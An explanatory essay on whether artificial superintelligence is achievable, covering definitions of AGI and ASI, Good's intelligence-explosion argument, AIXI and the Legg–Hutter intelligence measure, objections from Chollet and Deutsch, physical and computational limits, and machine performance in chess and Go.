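# Is Artificial Superintelligence Reachable, and What Breakthroughs Would Have to Come First?

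## AGI, superintelligence and what counts as a breakthrough

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about whether ASI is possible, whether it would arrive soon after AGI, and what discoveries are still needed to build AGI.

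These are separate questions. Someone can believe ASI is physically possible but a century away, because they think AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet. Another person might expect AGI within three years, with progress slowing sharply after that.

### What the two terms mean

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, try to give "AGI" and "superintelligence" usable definitions. They use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be well above human level on many of those tasks, since current models already are. Current models fall short of AGI because they lack breadth.

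Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI. An ASI has to beat large groups of experts in virtually every domain, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify however far it surpasses people in that single domain. They propose a comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group free to use any technology could in principle build an ASI first and then hand it the problem.

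The two definitions leave a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would be well past AGI but still short of ASI, though Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

Generality is also distinct from level of ability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts them as AGI for their generality alone. They fall short of the median-human definition.

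Company leaders also use "AGI" in different senses, which explains some of the disagreement about when it will arrive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed the press to "the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term only for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and expects it in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

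### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in a 2014 book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. One of these, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

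A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Companies are the nearest thing to it today, but AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out that Bostrom reserved the term for something far more powerful than any existing human group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

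Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. Numbers help most when a task can be split into parts. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast enough mind could spend its time working out how to build a better one.

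This matters for how quickly ASI might follow AGI. Once a human-level system exists, its owners can run it faster and make more copies largely by adding computers. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to ASI, even if no single one rose above human level. But they leave open how much near-identical copies would gain from working together, since human groups benefit greatly from having members with different skills. If a problem requires an idea that the underlying model cannot form, a million copies may get no further than one, and only a gain in quality would help.

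### Why superintelligence seems possible

The basic case that ASI can exist starts from the human brain. The brain is a physical organ and it thinks, so matter in the right arrangement can think. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* that if the brain is a mechanical system, a machine should in principle be able to emulate it. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which makes it more likely that engineers, who can plan, will produce something similar.

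The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers set Searle and Block's objection aside by measuring AI only by its behaviour. The definition of ASI above does the same, because a system can outperform a research field whether or not it has experiences. Penrose's proposal would matter here only if the new physics contributed to how well people solve problems.

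Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible. The argument that intelligence could go well beyond that level is that there is no reason to think evolution reached a maximum. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and those brains had to fit inside a skull. The best design under those constraints is unlikely to be the best design possible. "The human level is an arbitrary point," the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser. However, this argument doesn't show how or when engineers could build a more intelligent system.

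Digital minds would also have advantages that brains cannot acquire. Genewein and colleagues attribute these to engineers having an AI system's complete code, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run.

- **Speed.** Current models can take in several books in seconds, and more or faster hardware shortens the time they need to reason. According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster.
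- **Copying.** A copy of an AI system includes everything the original has learned. A human researcher takes years to train, and the next one takes just as long.
- **Memory.** Models already memorise large parts of the internet, and their working memory can grow with the hardware.
- **Shared experience.** When identical systems learn from different tasks, engineers can average the resulting adjustments and give every copy the benefit of all of them.

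Engineers can also pause a digital mind, back it up, or move it to a better machine. All these advantages grow as computers improve, so the gap between people and machines would widen even without new ideas about intelligence. But digital machines don't have every advantage. Analog computation may in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has also argued that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this limit may never need to. Even so, Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if that includes what groups of AI systems can do together.

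### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might quickly surpass us is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described a mechanism for this in 1959. Most later writers cite the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which runs as follows:

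1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would leave human intelligence far behind.
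5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to control it.

Good's starting point is above AGI, because a machine with the abilities of a median person would not design chips well. It is below ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because Good compared his machine with individuals, not whole research fields. The loop might begin earlier than Good supposed. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems no better at research than people would still speed up AI research, because there could be so many of them working so fast.

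Good did not estimate how much each generation of machines would improve on the last, and the speed of any intelligence explosion depends on that. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the design, expecting the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to speculate about later machines because other machines would be designing them.

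### The current approach

The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. Some have about a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters. The standard design is the transformer. Developers build these networks in stages. In the longest-established stage, pretraining, a network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of human-made text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors.

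Developers then train the model further, partly on examples of instructions carried out well and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more. The parameters stay fixed after training. When the model is in use, developers give it time to reason step by step before it answers, ways to look things up, and software tools such as a code interpreter.

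This approach can now do things it could not do a year or two ago. In the current text of their report, Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI has also put forward a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI also moved Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

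Current models are still clearly weak at learning during use, handling very large amounts of material, and planning robustly. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That may fairly describe everyday work with the model, but it is harder to reconcile with proofs of statements that human specialists had left open.

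### Extensions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current AI methods will not reach AGI without changes. Researchers disagree about how much has to change. Some of the necessary changes may come from more computing power and routine engineering. A breakthrough is an advance that neither would have produced.

An extension adds to the current approach without replacing its core. Step-by-step reasoning is an extension because a model that works through a problem before answering is still a pretrained transformer. Developers have only changed how they train it further and how long they let it run. A paradigm shift replaces the core, such as the architecture or the training method. One candidate is to run networks of spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses as brain cells do, on chips designed for them. Either kind of change can be a breakthrough,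 but many extensions are too routine to count as one.

The boundary between a paradigm shift and a development of the current approach is unclear. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models, which predict how a situation will change, among possible paradigm shifts, but they also discuss robust internal world models as a development of the current approach. The classification depends on whether engineers add such a model to a language model or replace the language model with it.

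For planning, it matters more whether researchers have identified the missing piece. They have identified continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. They can write a test for it, compare methods and track scores from year to year, and many are already working on it with the largest models. Researchers can't test for a discovery that nobody has conceived or measure progress towards it, and it might take one more idea or five. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to forecast, and expect them to come mainly after the current approach has reached its limits. Even the right idea could go unrecognised for a while, because its advantage might appear only at large scale, and reaching that scale would require heavy spending on a method that existing hardware and software may not suit.

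No one knows whether AGI requires any such discovery. Models produce confident falsehoods, and outsiders can easily hijack them by planting instructions in the text they read. Both problems may be signs of a deep flaw in the current approach, but both have eased to some degree from one generation of models to the next through extensions alone. That is some reason to think that the core can stay, though progress on the flaws researchers have identified is little evidence about any they haven't identified.

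## The upper limit of intelligence in theory: AIXI, physics and complexity

The claim that AI could go far beyond human intelligence needs a scale that extends past the human level. IQ tests cannot provide one because they rank people against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the maximum score.

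Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter both now work at Google DeepMind. Both contributed to the report by Genewein and colleagues, which treats AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, so the report is not independent support for the theory. But Hutter also helped prove some of the most damaging results about AIXI.

### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of the results can do better if they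 are biased.

Almost any task fits this form, since whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward. The score covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate, including environments that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Σ denotes the sum over all environments.

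A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity, because no short program produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score. The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers but then gives 58, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

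Three environments show how the weights work. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb it for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards in this table are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of a chess program | Reward of a simple learner |
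|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.004** | **0.138** |

The chess program plays perfectly, but the learner's total is more than thirty times higher. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a basic program that just records which actions have brought rewards. Programs that remember more of the past rank higher, and programs that also look ahead rank higher still. Legg and Hutter couldn't say where humans would rank. They suspected that people might not be far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

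The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. The table also illustrates a practical problem. Even perfect play at chess adds less than 0.001 to a score, and a realistic model of a cancer or an economy would need a far longer program than chess does. A system could therefore become much more useful to science while its score barely changed. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in our world.

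### How AIXI predicts and plans

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. The full definition fits on one line, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains what it does. AIXI combines a method of prediction devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s with exhaustive planning:

1. Treat every program that can run on the reference computer as a possible description of the environment.
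2. Give each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so that simple hypotheses start ahead.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations and rewards so far.
4. Use the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights, to predict the results of each possible action. Continue through every later action until the end of the agent's life, assuming the best choice at each point.
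5. Take the action with the highest expected total reward, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Suppose that AIXI can press one of two buttons. The left one has always given a reward of 0.5, and AIXI has never pressed the right one. Only two programs fit this history: a 5-bit program in which the right button gives no reward, and a 7-bit program in which it always gives 1. The shorter program is four times as probable, so the expected reward from the right button is 0.2, and AIXI presses the left button if only one press remains.

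With ten presses remaining, always pressing left would earn 5. Trying the right button once and then keeping to the better button would earn 10 with a probability of one-fifth and 4.5 with a probability of four-fifths. That averages 5.6, so AIXI tries the right button. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because planning leads it to explore whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward given up to get it.

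AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, provided that the score and the agent use the same reference computer. But it is optimal only on average, relative to its starting weights, and doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

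### What this implies for machines that can exist

If the score is a fair measure, "more intelligent than a human" has a definite meaning, and nothing in the mathematics makes the human level special. Intelligence is then a continuum with AIXI at the top. Genewein and colleagues add that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation.

Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Hutter reports that the same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without receiving the rules. That was good evidence that the theory describes something real, but the games were small, and the leading systems of 2026 were not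 developed from this program.

AIXI can never run on a computer. To carry out step 3, a computer would have to know what every program will output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). The Legg–Hutter score can't be computed either, because it depends on K, which no method can compute in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test from the score, but such a test can only sample environments.

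Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most time *t*. Choosing one action takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps, so each additional bit of program length doubles the work. With a limit of 1,000 bits, about as much information as a sentence of 125 characters, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. More computation brings more intelligence, but with this brute-force method, each small improvement soon requires an impractical amount of computation.

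Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which limits how efficient an engine can be but doesn't show how to build one. In the current approach, pretraining builds a predictor by compressing an enormous range of text, which they regard as a practical version of Solomonoff's method. Reinforcement learning and reasoning time could supply the planning. On this view, the current approach might reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. It assumes a sufficiently expressive network and a sufficiently powerful training method, and a breakthrough may be needed to meet one or both of these assumptions.

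### The choice of reference computer

The length of a program depends on the language, since a task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The weights in the Legg–Hutter score therefore depend on the choice of reference computer. For prediction alone, a poor choice adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length.

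Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. They constructed a reference computer on which one hypothesis starts with a very high weight. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but any departure brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never collects the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. A pure predictor avoids this problem because it observes what happens next whatever it predicted.

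The score can therefore depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. An AIXI built on a bad reference computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary one. There is also a reference computer on which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter had earlier listed among AIXI's merits that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, so it does not set AIXI apart.

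The obvious remedy is to use a "natural" reference computer. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference computers would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own constructions are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Extra exploration would also help, but an agent that must eventually test everything will take actions it has good reason to expect to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

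This result weakens AIXI as an absolute measure of intelligence more than it weakens the case that ASI is possible. ASI is defined by comparison with groups of human experts on tasks that people care about, which requires no universal weights. The result is also a warning about real agents, because a system with bad starting assumptions and too little exploration can remain wrong indefinitely, however much computing power it has.

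### An agent that stands outside its world

AIXI also models the world as separate from itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but has no body inside the game. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. It cannot represent the possibility that an event in the world will damage or alter its workings, and it cannot correctly model a second AIXI. A real AI runs on chips that can overheat, and it may share the world with many copies of itself.

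The simplest repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For certain sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this pattern, which a person would spot at once. An adversary would have to pick these sequences, and it is unknown whether the agent would ever produce them itself. A small correction to the probabilities lets the agent learn any environment that involves no chance.

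Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, went further and enlarged AIXI's set of hypotheses to include agents of AIXI's own kind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to groups of agents that predict themselves and one another. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard game theory recommends betrayal, even to a player facing an exact copy of itself. An agent that models itself as part of the world can take into account that its copy will make the same choice, and so it cooperates.

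The original objection is therefore much weaker, at least in theory. But all these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the theory applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. An agent with unlimited computing power has little reason to look for a more efficient design, and that search is most of what AI researchers do.

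### Chollet's objection that all intelligence is specialised

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejected the idea of general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His mathematical argument used the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular kind of problem. Human intelligence, he argued, is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is specialised for being an octopus. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive beyond a few days, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence.

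MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses coin tosses to answer the theorem. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. A second rule, due to Laplace, starts at 50% and adjusts to the tosses so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about a two-thirds chance. The second rule does almost as well as the first when the coin really has a 73% bias, and much better with most other coins. A person is even more general than the second rule and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff's method would find any pattern that a short enough program can generate.

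The no-free-lunch result concerns average performance over all possible sequences, nearly all of which have no pattern. In a world like that, seeing a thousand heads in a row would not help anyone predict the next toss. The actual world is full of regularities, and some methods are clearly more general in it than others. People have walked on the Moon, although nothing in human evolution prepared them for it, and an octopus could not have done so. As for children raised without culture, other people were always present during human evolution, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without them. Engineered systems may not have to depend on others in this way.

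The reply defeats the argument from the theorem against general intelligence, but part of Chollet's point still holds. Every agent is suited to some class of environments, and even AIXI is specialised in computable worlds with simple rules. Superintelligence depends on how broad that class is. The same dispute resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's leading AI researcher, called general intelligence "complete BS" because human abilities only appear general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect". Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain can be extremely general without being able to learn everything.

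In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, Chollet described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio concerns how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly round. If people are already close to the best possible ratio, there is little headroom between the best human performance and the best performance possible.

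AIXI gives some support for the existence of an upper bound on intelligence, because Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors on average across computable environments. It doesn't show how near humans are to that bound. The programmer Alex Towell argues in the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that people are limited because they can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them to one another a few at a time. Towell's example is predicting a protein's shape, which depends on the interactions of all its parts. Researchers with supercomputers had failed to do this for decades before AlphaFold succeeded. The number seven is a rough rule from psychology, so the argument is only suggestive. Machines also play chess and Go far better than the best humans, which shows that there is room above human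 level in those games at least.

### What physics allows

Physics sets limits on any thinking machine, and Genewein and colleagues list the main ones. The most useful for comparison with the brain comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. A device using the same power at room temperature could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

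Estimates of the brain's own computation are much lower. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because Landauer's limit applies to erased bits and Carlsmith's estimate to operations on numbers, so their ratio of seven million isn't the improvement that physics allows. A circuit that combines two 32-bit numbers and keeps one 32-bit result discards about 32 bits even with an ideal design, and ordinary circuits discard many more. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at Landauer's limit, or 7,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. His estimate also concerns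 what a digital computer would need to do the brain's work, which may differ greatly from the number of physical events in the brain. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's limit.

Today's hardware is far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, which is 35 times the power a brain uses. But an AI isn't restricted to the brain's 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

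The other physical limits are further away:

- **Bremermann's limit** concerns speed. A kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.
- **The Bekenstein bound** concerns storage. A one-kilogram sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.
- **The speed of light** limits how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. A fast nerve signal, at 100 metres per second, crosses a brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer of that size could in principle be as closely connected as a brain.

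Bremermann's limit rules out reaching superintelligence by brute force, however much hardware improves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at this limit for the age of the universe, would process fewer than 10⁹³ bits, but AIXItl would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps to choose a single action using programs of 1,000 bits. Any ASI will therefore have to rely on efficient methods of learning and search.

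### Limits from complexity, logic and experiment

Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, seem to need an amount of computation that grows extremely fast with their size. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every large case of this problem efficiently, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the limit applies to an ASI too, but only in the worst cases. In 2006, researchers found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, and for most purposes a route 1% longer would be good enough. Some cognitive scientists go further and argue that learning human-level AI from data is intractable.

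Beliefs about complexity can turn out to be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis is a widely used assumption that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of it.

Logic imposes limits that no amount of computation can remove. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Kurt Gödel had proved a few years earlier that any consistent system of mathematics that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that the human mind is not a computer, since people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Hutter replies that the argument treats minds as infallible deductive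 machines, which neither people nor learning machines are. If human mathematicians face the same limits, those limits give them no advantage over an AI.

Experiments take time as well. A trial of whether a drug prevents disease over ten years takes ten years, however fast the researchers think. An ASI could run many trials at once, choose them better, or find an early sign that predicts the result. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, but only if they were accurate enough. Measurements also have limited precision, and in systems such as the weather, small errors grow until long-range forecasts become unreliable.

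None of this settles whether an ASI could accomplish a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues make this point about "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. To prove a feat impossible, someone would have to show that it needs more energy, computation or information than the limits allow. Nobody knows how few experiments would be enough to understand ageing, or how much computation a good brain simulation requires. The limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but they leave room for machines far more capable than a human research institute.

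### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, accepts that AGI is possible but denies that it could be superior to people in kind, as people are to chimpanzees. He set out the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A computer is universal if it can run every possible program, given enough time and memory, and no other computer has a larger repertoire. Deutsch thinks that humans made a similar jump to universality in their ability to create explanations. People are "universal explainers", so they could come to understand anything that can be explained. An AI could think faster and remember more, but people can add to their own speed and memory with technology.

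Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that can do things humans in practice cannot. If Deutsch is right, such a mind could surpass humans only through greater speed and memory. ASI would still be possible, because it is defined only by performance, and a large enough population of fast human-level systems could meet that definition.

Universality also doesn't imply efficiency. A 1970s computer could in principle run any modern program, given enough memory and time, but it would take far longer than a modern machine. Better methods matter as much as better hardware. Two programs can both sort any list, but one might take a second and the other a century. Two universal explainers might likewise differ in how many bad ideas they try before they find a good one. Deutsch's argument doesn't establish that human methods of finding explanations are close to the best.

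Towell's point about working memory raises another difficulty, because external memory may not let a person consider more things at once. Deutsch could answer that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining them, and that people explained how to build AlphaFold. That is a fair defence of universality, but whether people or AlphaFold did the explaining may not matter to a patient who needs a new drug.

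Deutsch also argued, in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, that nobody understands how minds create explanations, and that AGI will require a philosophical breakthrough on this point. He rejected the idea that minds work by assigning probabilities to hypotheses and updating them with experience, which is what AIXI does. If he is right, AIXI idealises the wrong process, and AGI may depend on an idea that more computing power won't supply. Once somebody had that idea, however, greater speed, more memory and more copies could be enough to get from AGI to ASI without another new idea.

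## Board games and weather forecasts: how far machines have passed humans

Physical limits leave room for machines far more capable than people, but how much room depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can already play it perfectly. Chess, Go and weather forecasting are good places to look for room to improve because all three have exact scores going back decades.

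### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and the weaker player's expected score per game depends only on *D*, the gap between the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of ½. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points below, it is 1/101, or about 1%, the score from two draws and 98 losses in 100 games.

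The highest chess rating a person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The best chess programs are rated above 3,600 on their own lists. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would have scored one or two points in 100 games against such a program. The comparison is rough because programs are now rated on games against other programs, so the two scales may no longer match.

### Learning by self-play

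Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best professionals, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero covered the same range in days. It started from random play and used no human games, only the rules and games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, works as follows:

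1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the final result.
2. A search tries out continuations from that position. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet examined much. This produces a better set of move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the rules determine who won.
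4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero's network and its search improve each other. Its rating was 3,055 when the network chose moves without search and 5,185 with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739 on the same scale. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat that version in 100 games out of 100.

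AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. It played an enormous number of games in that time because 5,000 specialised chips were generating them at once. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

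### Why gains shrink near perfect play

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess.

Most experts believe that a chess game between perfect players would end in a draw. If so, a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. If a program made such a mistake in one game out of ten and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 55%, a lead of 35 rating points. If the program improved until it lost only one game in 50, the lead would fall to 7 points. Doubling the computing power of a program this good, even many times, could add almost nothing to its rating.

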